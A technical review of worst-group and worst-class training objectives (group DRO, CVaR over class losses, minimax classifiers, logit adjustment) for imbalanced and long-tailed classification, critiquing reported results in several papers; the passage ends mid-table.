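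### Weights that collapse onto one group

Group DRO can put nearly all its weight on one difficult group, which is risky if that group has only a few examples. Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, faced this problem when training on 734 chest scans. They defined eight groups by sex and diagnosis, and the smallest, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had five scans. To address this, they penalized the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the group weights and equal weights.

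Such a penalty can work if the algorithm includes it when choosing the weights. If the algorithm picks the weights that maximise the weighted average loss minus β times the divergence, each group's weight is proportional to exp(loss/β). For the four-group example with β = 0.1, the weights are 0.03, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.67. These are the same as after ten updates of group DRO, but here they change only if the losses change. A larger β makes the weights more equal. This objective is a version of the entropic risk measure.

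In the published formulas of Johnny and colleagues, however, the penalty appears only in the network's loss. It doesn't depend on the network's parameters, and the rule for updating the weights leaves it out, so its strength should have no effect on training. Their results vary without a clear pattern. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the proportion of cases found. Averaged over diagnoses and the two sexes, F1 was 0.804 without a penalty and 0.759, 0.787, 0.815 and 0.787 as the strength rose from 0.1 to 1. Focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult examples, scored 0.777. With only 155 validation scans, random variation could explain much of the difference between these scores, so the best one is weak evidence for the penalty.

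Another weakness of the update rule is that it counts the loss of any group missing from a batch as zero. If each batch contains eight scans drawn at random, a group with five scans appears in about 5 per cent of the batches, and a group with 125 scans appears in about 75 per cent. The smaller group would need a loss about 14 times as high for its weight to grow as fast. The original algorithm avoids this imbalance by picking groups with equal probability.

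### Uncertainty within a group

Five scans also give little information about what future patients in the group will look like. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces each group's loss with its highest value over all data distributions close to the group's training data. The paper measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the examples of one distribution must move to match another.

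Their algorithm adds a stage to group DRO that shifts every training example in the direction that raises its loss, with a penalty for moving far. It then updates the group weights using the losses on the shifted examples and takes a weighted gradient step on the parameters. Each example needs several extra gradient computations, so training is slower. The C/√n adjustment addresses the same uncertainty with much less computation, but it only changes how much a group counts, whereas shifting the examples also changes what the classifier learns from the group.

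### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from a trained model about a single person's data. The usual training method clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise to the total. This conflicts with worst-group training because, if the algorithm multiplies a small group's gradients by a large weight, clipping can shorten them to the same length as everyone else's.

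*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) describes an algorithm that applies the group weights when it draws each batch. A group with a weight of 0.4 supplies 40 per cent of the examples, so the gradients do not need to be multiplied by the weights. Sampling a small group more often would weaken its members' privacy, so the algorithm clips gradients to a shorter length for groups it samples heavily.

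They tested the method at a privacy level of ε = 1, where replacing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from a very small allowance. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The CelebA task was to predict sex, with groups defined by sex and hair colour. The digits dataset had few images of 8s, and the groups in the bank data were defined by fraud and age.

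| Method | Digits | CelebA | Bank fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary private training | 20.4 | 16.7 | 0.9 |
| Private training with weighted losses | 62.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| Adaptive sampling and clipping | 75.2 | 64.4 | 46.3 |

Average accuracy across groups was also higher than with ordinary private training on all three datasets. But on bank fraud, the new method barely improved on weighted losses and still misclassified more than half of the worst group. The privacy guarantee protects each person's features and label but not their group membership. It also limits how far any one example can move the model, so an extremely small group may have too little influence for its results to improve, however heavily the algorithm weights it.

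## Worst-class objectives under class imbalance

A rare class resembles a small group, except that the features can reveal an example's group but, in any nontrivial problem, do not always reveal its class. Where classes overlap, no single classifier is best for all of them, so the developer has to decide how much each class's errors count. Xu and colleagues showed that any fixed set of class weights can leave an error that more data does not remove, because a different set may turn out to be the right one. They proposed minimising conditional value at risk (CVaR) over the class losses instead.

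### What a fixed weighting costs

Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and η(x) is the probability that an example with features x belongs to class 1. The developer multiplies errors on class 0 by m₀ and errors on class 1 by m₁. Predicting 1 then has an expected cost of m₀(1 − η(x)), and predicting 0 has an expected cost of m₁η(x). The best classifier therefore predicts 1 whenever

η(x) > m₀ / (m₀ + m₁).

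With equal multipliers, the threshold is 0.5. Changing the multipliers only moves the threshold, so two weightings give different predictions for exactly the examples whose η lies between their thresholds.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data that have a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one version, 90 per cent of the examples are in class 0 and η(x) = x⁹. If a classifier predicts class 1 whenever x is above t, its errors are

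class 0 error = 1 − t/0.9 + t¹⁰/9, and class 1 error = t¹⁰.

The table shows the best classifier for four objectives, starting with the one that gives class 1 the least weight.

| Objective | Weight of class 1 | Threshold for x | Threshold for η | Class 0 error | Class 1 error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.10 | 0.926 | 0.50 | 0.023 | 0.463 | 0.067 |
| CVaR over classes, α = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.877 | 0.31 | 0.055 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
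| Worst class | 0.397 | 0.807 | 0.145 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| Balanced | 0.50 | 0.774 | 0.10 | 0.148 | 0.077 | 0.141 |

These error rates come from integrating over x. The formula Xu and colleagues print for the average-loss classifier's error on class 0 omits a division by the share of class 0, so it gives 0.120 instead of 0.023.

Balancing the classes reverses the problem here, since class 0 now has almost twice the error of class 1. The errors are still unequal under equal weights because one class is harder to recognise than the other.

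Now suppose a developer trains on average loss and later learns that the balanced error was what mattered. The average-loss classifier has a balanced error of 0.243, while the best possible is 0.113. The gap of 0.130 remains even with unlimited data. Xu and colleagues prove that such a gap is at most

(m₀ + m₁) × (distance between the two thresholds for η) × (probability that η lies between them),

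where m₀ and m₁ are the multipliers that should have been used. In the example, this is 5.56 × 0.4 × 0.152 = 0.337. The bound is loose, but it shows when the choice of weights is harmless. If the classes barely overlap, η is almost always close to 0 or 1, few examples lie between the thresholds, and every reasonable weighting leads to nearly the same classifier.

Xu and colleagues call this gap irreducible error. Unlike a group's irreducible error, which no classifier can remove, this gap would disappear if the threshold were moved.

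The rest of the excess error comes from estimating η with limited data, and this part shrinks as n grows. If η changes no faster than some constant rate and there are d features, the bound on it falls in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)). Halving the bound takes eight times as much data with one feature and about 4,000 times as much with ten. The bound is also proportional to m₀ + m₁, which is 2 for average loss and 5.56 for the balanced average, so putting more weight on a rare class makes the objective harder to estimate.

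### CVaR over class losses

Label conditional value at risk (LCVaR) is the share-weighted CVaR of the class losses, which caps each class's weight at its share divided by α. In the example with α = 0.5, class 1 can have a weight of at most 0.20. Minimising LCVaR cuts class 1's error from 0.463 to 0.270 and raises overall error by one percentage point. If the distribution of features within each class stays the same, the resulting classifier has an error of at most 0.098 in any population where class 1 makes up no more than 20 per cent, compared with up to 0.111 for the average-loss classifier.

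As α falls further, the threshold for x moves down until both classes have an error of 0.117. This happens when class 1 has a weight of 0.397, which the cap first allows at α = 0.1/0.397, or about 0.25. Every smaller α gives the same classifier. The cap then allows more weight on class 1, but lowering that class's error further would make class 0 the worse class, and the worst-case weights would move to class 0.

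This helps explain why the choice of α made little difference in the synthetic experiments of Xu and colleagues, who varied the share of class 1 from 20 per cent down to 2 per cent. LCVaR gives the worst-class solution when α is below about 0.45 at a 20 per cent share, and below about 0.07 at a 2 per cent share. On real data they tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and similar values would mostly fall below the limit on the synthetic data too. The correspondence is only approximate, because they trained logistic regression on cross-entropy, and equal cross-entropy does not guarantee equal error rates.

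In Xu and colleagues' plots, LCVaR had a lower worst-class error than average-loss or balanced training, and its two class errors stayed close together. The worst-class error even fell as class 1 became rarer, which they attribute to how they built the data. The exact solution supports this explanation, since the lowest possible worst-class error is 0.167 when class 1 has 20 per cent of the examples and 0.043 when it has 2 per cent.

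### The least favourable class frequencies

In classical decision theory, the worst-class solution is the minimax rule, which is the best classifier for the least favourable prior (the class frequencies that make the task hardest). In *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, Choi and Seo (2025) base their training method on this result.

Suppose the share of class 1 in the example changes, but the features within each class do not. The lowest achievable overall error is 0.067 when class 1 makes up 10 per cent of the population, 0.098 at 20 per cent, 0.117 at 39.7 per cent and 0.113 at 50 per cent. It drops to zero when everyone belongs to the same class. The least favourable share is 39.7 per cent, which equals class 1's weight in the worst-class solution.

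The overall error of a fixed classifier is a straight-line function of the share of class 1, with slope equal to the class 1 error minus the class 0 error. This line never goes below the curve showing the lowest achievable error at each share, and it touches the curve at the share for which the classifier is best. If the curve is smooth, the line touching it at its peak is flat, so the classifier for that line has equal errors on the two classes.

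Equal class errors do not by themselves make a classifier minimax, since a coin toss has an error of 0.5 on both classes. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* explains that a rule with equal class errors is minimax if it also achieves the minimum average error at the class proportions where that minimum is highest. With discrete features, the curve of minimum average error against class proportions can have a sharp corner at its peak, and equalising the errors may then require choosing at random between two predictions. *Softmin Discrete Minimax Classifier for Imbalanced Classes and Prior Probability Shifts* proposes a randomised rule that nearly equalises the errors and that developers can add to a trained network.

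The box-constrained method also lets the developer restrict the range of class frequencies. The caps in LCVaR impose a similar restriction. At α = 0.5, class 1 can make up at most 20 per cent of the population. The lowest achievable error is still rising when class 1 reaches 20 per cent, so LCVaR selects the best classifier for that share.

*Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2007) instead minimises the largest regret over the possible class frequencies, where regret is a classifier's overall error minus the lowest achievable error at the same frequencies. If any frequencies are possible, this gives the same classifier as the minimax rule in the example, because regret is largest when everyone belongs to one class, and there the lowest achievable error is zero. The two rules differ if the range is narrower. If class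 1 makes up between 10 and 20 per cent of the population, the minimax classifier, with a threshold of 0.877, has a regret of up to 0.010. Raising the threshold to 0.901 reduces the largest regret to 0.003.

### A separate cap for each class

LCVaR uses the same α for every class. Xu and colleagues also propose label heterogeneous CVaR (LHCVaR), in which each class i has its own αᵢ and its weight can be at most pᵢ/αᵢ. Its threshold formula is the smallest value, over all ρ, of

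ρ + (p₁/α₁) max(L₁ − ρ, 0) + … + (pₖ/αₖ) max(Lₖ − ρ, 0).

This is still a coherent risk measure because it is the worst average over a set of weightings. Separate caps could help, for example, a hospital that expects one disease to become much more common and the others to stay at their current levels.

Choosing a cap for every class would be laborious, so Xu and colleagues calculate them from two settings, c and κ:

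αᵢ = c × pᵢ^(1/κ) / [p₁^(1/κ) + … + pₖ^(1/κ)],

where c is at most 1. Their default is κ = 1, which reduces the formula to αᵢ = c × pᵢ. Every class can then have a weight of up to pᵢ/αᵢ = 1/c. This is at least 1, and no weight can exceed 1 anyway. The caps therefore never bind, and LHCVaR is simply the maximum class loss, whatever the value of c.

Very large values of κ give every class the same αᵢ, which turns LHCVaR into LCVaR with a tail fraction of c/k. Caps can then bind only if c is large enough. According to the published version of their paper, Xu and colleagues used c = 0.01 when comparing values of κ on the synthetic data. With that setting, no cap binds for any κ at any of the class shares they tested. All the versions they compared had the same objective, which would explain why κ seemed not to matter.

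### How the guarantee weakens for rare classes

A classifier chosen for its low worst-class loss in training can still do badly on new examples. Xu and colleagues bound the difference for any set of permitted weightings. With k classes and n training examples, the allowance for class i is

4kC/√(pᵢn) + √[ln(k/δ) / (2pᵢ²n)],

where C measures how flexible the classifiers are and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Each class's allowance counts in proportion to its weight, and the bound uses the worst permitted weighting. The loss in this result is a margin loss between 0 and 1, which also penalises correct predictions that are too close to the boundary.

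If a class becomes 100 times rarer, the bound's first term grows tenfold and its second term grows a hundredfold. Suppose there are two classes and 10,000 examples, and the bound should hold with 95 per cent probability. The second term is then 0.136 for a class with 10 per cent of the examples and 1.36 for a class with 1 per cent. At 1.36, the bound is uninformative for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

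Part of this growth comes from the method of proof. Xu and colleagues also analyse data with a fixed number nᵢ of examples from each class i, where the second term becomes √[ln(k/δ) / (2nᵢ)]. They describe this result as slightly stronger, but the improvement is large for rare classes. The term falls to 0.043 for the class with 10 per cent of the examples and to 0.136 for the class with 1 per cent.

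The bound gives a reason to prefer LCVaR to the maximum loss when some classes are tiny. LCVaR limits a class's weight to pᵢ/α, so the second term in the first version of the bound contributes at most √[ln(k/δ)/(2n)]/α per class, however rare the class is. With 10,000 examples and α = 0.1, this limit is 0.136. The maximum loss and LHCVaR with its default settings can both put all the weight on a class with only a few examples.

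### Small gains on Covertype

Xu and colleagues tested the objectives on one real dataset, Covertype, where the task is to predict which of seven types of forest covers a patch of land. They trained logistic regression on 11,340 examples with 53 features and tested it on 565,892.

| Objective | Overall error | Worst-class error |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.3275 | 0.5111 |
| Balanced | 0.3765 | 0.5333 |
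| LCVaR | 0.3384 | 0.5037 |
| LHCVaR | 0.3979 | 0.4907 |

LHCVaR had the lowest worst-class error, but it beat average-loss training by only two percentage points and raised overall error by seven. LCVaR lowered worst-class error by less than a point and raised overall error by about one. With every method, the classifier misclassified about half of the worst class. Balanced training did worse than average-loss training on both measures. This can happen if the hardest class is not among the rarest, because balancing then takes weight away from it.

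A second table in the paper, which gives results for several values of α, conflicts with the first. Both tables list a worst-class error of 0.5037 for LCVaR with α = 0.1, but the second lists an overall error of 0.4060 instead of 0.3384. If the higher figure is correct, LCVaR lowered worst-class error by less than one point and raised overall error by almost eight. The second table also lists a worst-class error of 0.4932 for α = 0.05, almost as low as LHCVaR's, and 0.5474 for α = 0.01, which is higher than with average-loss training.

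The LHCVaR results in this table show roughly how much the figures vary for reasons unrelated to the objective. Xu and colleagues used c = 0.05 with κ = 0.8, 1 and 1.2. No cap binds at these settings, so all three runs minimised the maximum class loss, yet their worst-class errors were 0.5408, 0.4907 and 0.5050. This five-point spread is larger than any improvement over average-loss training in the first table, so the experiment doesn't establish that either method helps on Covertype.

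Differences in optimisation may explain the spread. To speed up training, Xu and colleagues calculate ρ directly from the class losses, but their printed formula always gives ρ = 0. Used literally, it would turn LCVaR into a multiple of the average loss and LHCVaR with κ = 1 into a multiple of the balanced loss. The formula is probably a misprint, because on the synthetic data both methods behaved very differently from average-loss and balanced training.

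### Worst-class training of neural networks

Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, tested LCVaR on image networks, computing it on small batches instead of the full dataset. They used adversarial training, which slightly alters each training image to raise the network's loss, so that the network learns to resist such changes. Their main dataset, CIFAR-10, has ten equally common classes of small photographs, so the worst class did badly because it was hard to recognise rather than rare.

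On altered test images, accuracy for the worst class was 23.5 per cent with average-loss training and 24.4 per cent with LCVaR. On unaltered images, it was 63.3 and 63.4 per cent. When Pethick and colleagues instead stopped training at the point with the best worst-class accuracy on separate data, average-loss training reached 28.6 per cent on altered images and LCVaR reached 24.5 per cent.

Their own method reached 32.0 per cent in the first comparison and 32.6 in the second. It draws half of the training images evenly from all classes and the other half according to class weights that grow with past losses, much like the weights in group DRO. In effect, it minimises half the mean class loss plus half the maximum. With ten classes, the worst class can have a weight of at most 0.55, the same cap as in LCVaR with α = 0.18. Pethick and colleagues attribute part of the difference in results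 to the high variance of CVaR estimates. A batch of 128 images contains only about 13 from each class, so LCVaR can easily pick the wrong classes.

Choi and Seo studied rare classes directly. In their hardest version of CIFAR-10, five classes have 5,000 training images each and the other five have 50 each. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Worst class | Average over classes |
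|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 3.2 | 56.8 |
| Loss weighted by inverse class size | 6.1 | 58.2 |
| Scores adjusted for class size | 41.7 | 72.2 |
| Worst-class training with weighted losses | 27.4 | 64.5 |
| Choi and Seo's method | 51.5 | 65.9 |

The fourth method, by Choi and Seo, updates the class weights in the same way as group DRO but differs from it in two main ways. First, instead of multiplying the losses, it adds a multiple of ln(pᵢ/wᵢ) to the network's score for class i during training, where pᵢ is the class's share of the training data and wᵢ is its current weight. This lowers the score of any class whose weight exceeds its share, so the network learns to give that class higher scores to compensate. The adjustment is removed at test time, so the network predicts that class more often. In the synthetic example, with weights of 0.603 and 0.397, this moves the threshold for η from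 0.5 to 0.145, the worst-class solution. Unlike a multiplier on the loss, the adjustment still has an effect when the network fits every training example.

Choi and Seo's second change is to shift a fixed fraction of the total weight towards the worst class, or the worst few. This only requires identifying those classes, whereas Group DRO's updates depend on the size of each class's estimated loss, which is unreliable for a class with few examples. Because a network's training errors can all be close to zero, Choi and Seo measure class errors on a held-out fifth of the training data, then return these examples to the training set for a final stage.

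Most of the improvement came from adjusting the scores, which alone raised worst-class accuracy from 27.4 to 43.7 per cent. The new update rule then added about eight points, but it didn't help when combined with weighted losses.

Choi and Seo calculate that with 16 examples per class, the true worst class is among the three with the highest measured errors more than 99 per cent of the time. In the experiment above, however, they set aside only ten images from each rare class and raised the weight of one class at a time, which the calculation does not cover. With average-loss training, the two worst classes had true errors of 0.96 and 0.89. Given ten images from each, the model would misclassify all twenty about a fifth of the time, leaving the two classes tied. Picking the wrong one may do little harm, since both need more weight.

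The gain for the worst class also came with lower accuracy on the others. Adjusting the scores for class size gave an average accuracy six points higher than Choi and Seo's method. With more examples, their method lost its advantage even on the worst class. In a version of CIFAR-10 where class sizes fall gradually from 5,000 to 500, it reached 74.5 per cent on the worst class and 81.1 per cent on average. A method that gives rare classes a wider margin and reweights them late in training reached 76.9 and 86.0 per cent.

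## Data with many classes and few examples of most

Long-tailed collections can have thousands of classes, many with fewer than 20 examples. Any single rare class has almost no effect on a share-weighted objective, while an equal-weighted one can depend on a few images. Most methods for long-tailed data instead correct for class frequency and aim for a high average over classes. They have raised that average, but in recent benchmarks the worst class usually has an accuracy of 10 per cent or less.

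### A class with 13 examples

Suppose 1,000 classes follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common class has half as many examples as the most common, the third has a third as many, and so on. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, the most common class then has about 13,400 examples (13.4 per cent) and the rarest has about 13 (0.013 per cent).

With share-weighted CVaR at α = 0.05, the rarest class can have at most 0.27 per cent of the weight. If its error rate rose from 0 to 1, CVaR would rise by less than 0.003. Even if the rarest classes had the highest losses, the tail would contain about 312 of them. If one of the two most common classes had the highest loss, it would fill the tail and leave no weight for any rare class.

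Equal class weights remove this limit. At α = 0.05, CVaR becomes the average loss of the 50 worst classes. The rarest class can then get 2 per cent of the weight, so each of its examples can count 150 times as much as in average-loss training. Under the maximum class loss, each can count about 7,500 times as much.

A few labelling mistakes can then redirect training. Suppose annotators wrongly give the rarest label to one in a thousand examples of the most common class. That makes 13 mistakes, which is half of the examples with the rarest label. A classifier that recognises every image correctly would have a measured error of 50 per cent on this class, and a worst-class objective would keep training it to reproduce the mistakes.

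Correctly labelled examples can also mislead. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, note that the few images of a rare class often share a setting. If most pictures of speedboats show open sea, a network can learn to recognise the water instead of the boat. They trained one network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 equally common classes of small photographs, and another on a long-tailed version, CIFAR100-LT. For each test image, they mapped the regions each network used to recognise the true class. The two networks' maps matched closely for common classes but much less for rare ones. This suggests reliance on backgrounds but doesn't prove it, since a network that has barely learned a class might also use the wrong regions. In either case, giving the same few images more weight doesn't help the network distinguish the boat from the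 water.

Artificial examples don't necessarily help. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* describes generating them near the boundary between each class and the class most easily confused with it. This lowered few-shot accuracy on CIFAR100-LT by about four points. For rare classes, the most easily confused class was often a common one, and the artificial examples ended up too close to the common class.

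### What frequency bands hide

Pooling classes of similar frequency makes training less dependent on individual examples. In *Training Over-parameterized Models with Non-decomposable Objectives*, Narasimhan and Menon (2021) considered accuracy on the worst of 100 classes too strict a target for most of their experiments on CIFAR100-LT. They pooled the rarest 10 per cent of classes into one band and the rest into another, and maximised the lower of the two average accuracies. This raised the lower average from 8.2 to 40.7 per cent and the average over all classes from 44.1 to 46.2 per cent.

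But ten classes can average about 41 per cent when nine are at 45 per cent and one is at zero. When Narasimhan and Menon trained for the single worst of the 100 classes, its accuracy reached only 10.7 per cent, and average accuracy fell by 4.5 points.

Du and Wu (2023), in *No One Left Behind*, object to the usual practice of reporting results for many-shot, medium-shot and few-shot groups of classes. They compared five published methods on CIFAR100-LT. Average accuracy ranged from 42.2 to 51.2 per cent, but accuracy on the worst class was only between 2 and 5 per cent. Some few-shot classes also did better than classes in the other groups, so a method can improve the few-shot average without helping the worst class.

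*Long-tailed Species Recognition in the NACTI Wildlife Dataset* (2025) reports an overall accuracy of 99.4 per cent. On a second test set designed to reduce bias, the paper's best long-tail model misclassified all 63 images of horses, labelling 28 as domestic cows and 19 as red deer.

The class loss for horses weights all these mistakes equally. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification*, argue that some mistakes, such as classifying a patient with a rare disease as healthy, matter more than others. They propose measuring the false head rate, which is how often a classifier mistakes examples of rare classes for common ones. Their training method also lets the developer set a separate penalty for each pair of true and predicted classes. A worst-class objective could use the same penalties in its loss function.

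### Rare classes and difficult classes

Some classes are hard to recognise however many examples they have. Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, trained networks on balanced and long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100 and evaluated them on the same test images. On the balanced version, average-loss training reached 72.4 per cent accuracy on average and 42.2 per cent on the worst class. Class size cannot explain this 30-point gap, though chance explains part of it because each class had only 50 test images. On the long-tailed version, average accuracy fell to 43.3 per cent and worst-class accuracy to zero.

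Rare classes can also be the easier ones. *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025) cites earlier findings that some rare classes have higher accuracy than common ones. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition*, report an example on iNaturalist, a dataset of 8,142 species. With ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy was 68.7 per cent on many-shot species and 58.8 per cent on few-shot species. With LOS, a recent method for long-tailed data, accuracy was 68.5 per cent on many-shot species and 72.1 per cent on few-shot species, so the rare species were on average easier to recognise once training compensated for the imbalance.

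Shinde, Shrey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Costs*, propose detecting difficult classes from the entropy of the network's predictions. For predicted probabilities q₁ to qₖ, this is

entropy = −(q₁ ln q₁ + … + qₖ ln qₖ),

which is zero when the network is certain and highest when it considers all classes equally likely. They used a ten-class collection, CIFAR-10-LT, in which the most common class had 50 times as many images as the rarest. The rank correlation between a class's average entropy partway through training and its final test accuracy was −0.94, so the classes with the most uncertain predictions almost always ended up with the lowest accuracy.

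Shinde and colleagues conclude that entropy captures a class's inherent difficulty and not just its frequency. Their evidence doesn't separate difficulty from frequency, because a network is also likely to be uncertain about a class it has rarely seen. Their examples of easy classes are airplanes and cars, the two most common classes in the usual version of this dataset. At this imbalance, airplanes would have 5,000 images, while two of their difficult classes, dogs and horses, would have about 570 and 240. Comparing classes of equal size would be a better test.

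Entropy could still be a useful warning sign, whatever its cause. Shinde and colleagues use it in a loss function that adjusts class weights during training. Removing entropy from the formula lowered overall accuracy on CIFAR100-LT from 49.8 to 44.8 per cent, but they don't report accuracy for the worst class.

A correction based only on class size ignores difficulty, so it favours even the rare classes that are already easy.

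### Correcting scores by the logarithm of class frequency

The most widely used frequency correction, logit adjustment, changes the scores (logits) that a network computes for each class. The network turns its scores s₁ to sₖ into probabilities by dividing exp(s_y) by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. After average-loss training, these probabilities approximate P(y | x), the probability of class y given features x. By Bayes' rule,

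P(y | x) = p_y × P(x | y) / P(x),

where p_y is the share of class y in the training data. If all classes are equally common in the test data, the best prediction is the class with the highest P(x | y), and so the highest P(y | x)/p_y. Taking logarithms gives

adjusted score = s_y − ln p_y.

Subtracting the logarithm of the number of training examples, ln n_y, gives the same predictions, because the two corrections differ by a constant. In the Zipf example, the rarest class gains ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 relative to the most common. The classifier then ranks the rarest class above the most common one unless the original network assigns the most common one more than 1,000 times the probability. The derivation assumes that each class has the same distribution of images in training and in use. Li and Zhang derive weighting by inverse class frequency from the same assumption.

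A developer can apply the correction after training or build it into the loss. Balanced Softmax builds it into the loss by adding ln p_y to each score during training only. It is Choi and Seo's adjustment with the same weight for every class.

Narasimhan and Menon show that this loss also sets a margin between each pair of classes. For an example of class y, it equals

ln[1 + sum over other classes j of exp(ln(n_j/n_y) − (s_y − s_j))].

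The loss is small only if the true class's score exceeds the score of each other class j by clearly more than ln(n_j/n_y). An example of the rarest class therefore has a small loss only if its class scores well over 6.9 higher than the most common class. An example of the most common class can have a small loss even if the rarest class scores higher. LDAM, another popular loss, also gives rarer classes larger margins.

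Logit adjustment targets the average over classes, not the worst class. Wang and colleagues derive the ideal classifier for each objective under cross-entropy, assuming unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier.

| Objective | Predicted probability of class y is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Average loss | P(y \| x) |
| Equal-weighted average of class losses | P(y \| x) / p_y |
| Worst-class loss | λ_y × P(y \| x) / p_y |

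The multiplier λ_y is the weight of class y in the worst-case weighting, and depends on the class's difficulty. If the frequency correction leaves all classes with the same loss, it is also the worst-class solution. Otherwise, the difficult classes need a further correction that can't be determined from their frequency. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) treats a class's size and the strength of its signal as separate quantities. It derives the post-training adjustment that is best for the worst class, but only for equally strong signals.

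### Retraining only the final layer

A network's final layer computes the class scores from features that the earlier layers extract. In classifier retraining, the developer trains the whole network on the long-tailed data, then freezes everything except the final layer and retrains that layer on batches with equal numbers of examples from each class. This can work because features learned mostly from common classes are often useful for recognising rare ones.

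*A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline* retrains the final layer of networks already trained with Balanced Softmax. That loss corrects the scores, but most of the training examples still come from common classes. Retraining raised few-shot accuracy by a further 5.2 points on CIFAR100-LT and 9.8 points on Places-LT, a scene dataset with 365 classes. Like logit adjustment, this method weights all classes equally, so it has no way to find the one with the worst performance.

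### Training for the worst class

Narasimhan and Menon adapt logit adjustment to the worst-class objective by learning the multipliers λ. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Measure each class's accuracy on separate validation data, and raise the multipliers of the classes with low accuracy relative to the others.
2. Train the network for a few dozen steps with its scores adjusted by ln(p_y/λ_y).

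They also tested a simpler method, which trains on average loss and then chooses the adjustments that maximise worst-class accuracy on the validation data. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT, average | CIFAR-10-LT, worst class | CIFAR100-LT, average | CIFAR100-LT, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 75.0 | 56.3 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Average loss, then adjustment | 76.6 | 71.1 | 27.9 | 10.3 |
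| Worst-class training | 78.6 | 73.1 | 38.9 | 10.7 |
| Worst-class training, then adjustment | 76.6 | 73.0 | 29.8 | 6.8 |

With ten classes, adjusting the scores after training achieves most of the gain for the worst class without retraining. With 100 classes, the adjustment lowers average accuracy much more. Combining the two methods does worse for the worst class than either alone, because the adjustments overfit the validation data. On CIFAR-10-LT, the same algorithm with weighted losses instead of adjusted scores reached 61.9 per cent accuracy on the worst class, compared with 66.4 per cent from correcting for class frequency alone.

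These results depend on validation data that a developer may not have. Narasimhan and Menon used 5,000 validation images spread evenly over the classes, or 50 per class on CIFAR100-LT. The rarest class has five training images, so the validation set contained ten times as many images of that class as the training set.

Wang and colleagues combined this approach with distillation, in which a student network learns from the probabilities that a teacher network assigns to each class. They tried average-loss, balanced and worst-class objectives for both networks. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR100-LT, in per cent.

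| Training | Worst class | Average over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, no teacher | 0.0 | 43.3 |
| Balanced, no teacher | 3.8 | 47.6 |
| Worst-class, no teacher | 10.3 | 44.3 |
| Worst-class teacher, AdaMargin student | 12.5 | 42.9 |
| Worst-class teacher, worst-class student | 13.2 | 31.9 |

Worst-class training without a teacher raised worst-class accuracy by ten points and did not lower the average. Using the worst-class objective for both teacher and student added three more points but lowered the average by twelve. AdaMargin, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues included only as a baseline, sets margins from the teacher's confidence. It achieved nearly the same worst-class accuracy while lowering the average much less.

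A teacher doesn't need to be accurate on the worst class. The average-loss teacher had zero accuracy on its worst class, but a student trained on its probabilities with the worst-class objective reached a worst-class accuracy of 12.3 per cent. A teacher that never ranks a class first can still give it a higher probability on images of that class than on other images, and the student's multipliers can raise those probabilities enough to change the prediction.

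Du and Wu retrain only the final layer but replace cross-entropy with

−(1/k) × [ln a₁ + … + ln aₖ],

where a_c is the average probability that the network gives to the true label for examples of class c, after correcting for class frequency. Minimising this maximises the geometric mean of the k averages. Raising a class from 0.02 to 0.04 lowers the loss as much as raising another from 0.4 to 0.8. As a function of the class losses 1 − a_c, this aggregator is convex and monotone, but it is not coherent because it is neither positively homogeneous nor translation-invariant. Like a mixture of the mean and CVaR, it gives some weight to every class and more to the worst.

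On CIFAR100-LT, this raised the lowest class accuracy from 0 to 6 per cent for a network trained with cross-entropy, and from 5 to 9 per cent for one trained with PaCo, a stronger method. Averaging the predictions of PaCo's old and new final layers raised it to 15 per cent, while overall accuracy fell from 51.2 to 49.8 per cent. On ImageNet-LT, where each class has 50 test images, the lowest class accuracy rose from 0 to 2 per cent, or from no correct predictions to one.

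Much of the improvement came from retraining with a frequency correction. Du and Wu also retrained the final layer of the cross-entropy network with frequency-weighted cross-entropy, and accuracy on the worst CIFAR100-LT class reached 4 per cent. The geometric mean therefore added two percentage points, which is two of the 100 test images in a class.

### Worst-class accuracy in recent benchmarks

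Zhu and colleagues tested eight existing methods, including Du and Wu's, with a newer type of network, a small vision transformer. No method exceeded 10 per cent on the worst class in ImageNet-LT or 8 per cent on the worst class in CIFAR100-LT. The table shows some of these methods, followed by Zhu and colleagues' own, CAR.

| Method | ImageNet-LT, worst class in training (%) | ImageNet-LT, worst class in test (%) | ImageNet-LT, overall test (%) | CIFAR100-LT, worst class in test (%) |
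|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by class size | 84.6 | 0 | 48.1 | 0 |
| Balanced Softmax | 91.8 | 6 | 54.6 | 5 |
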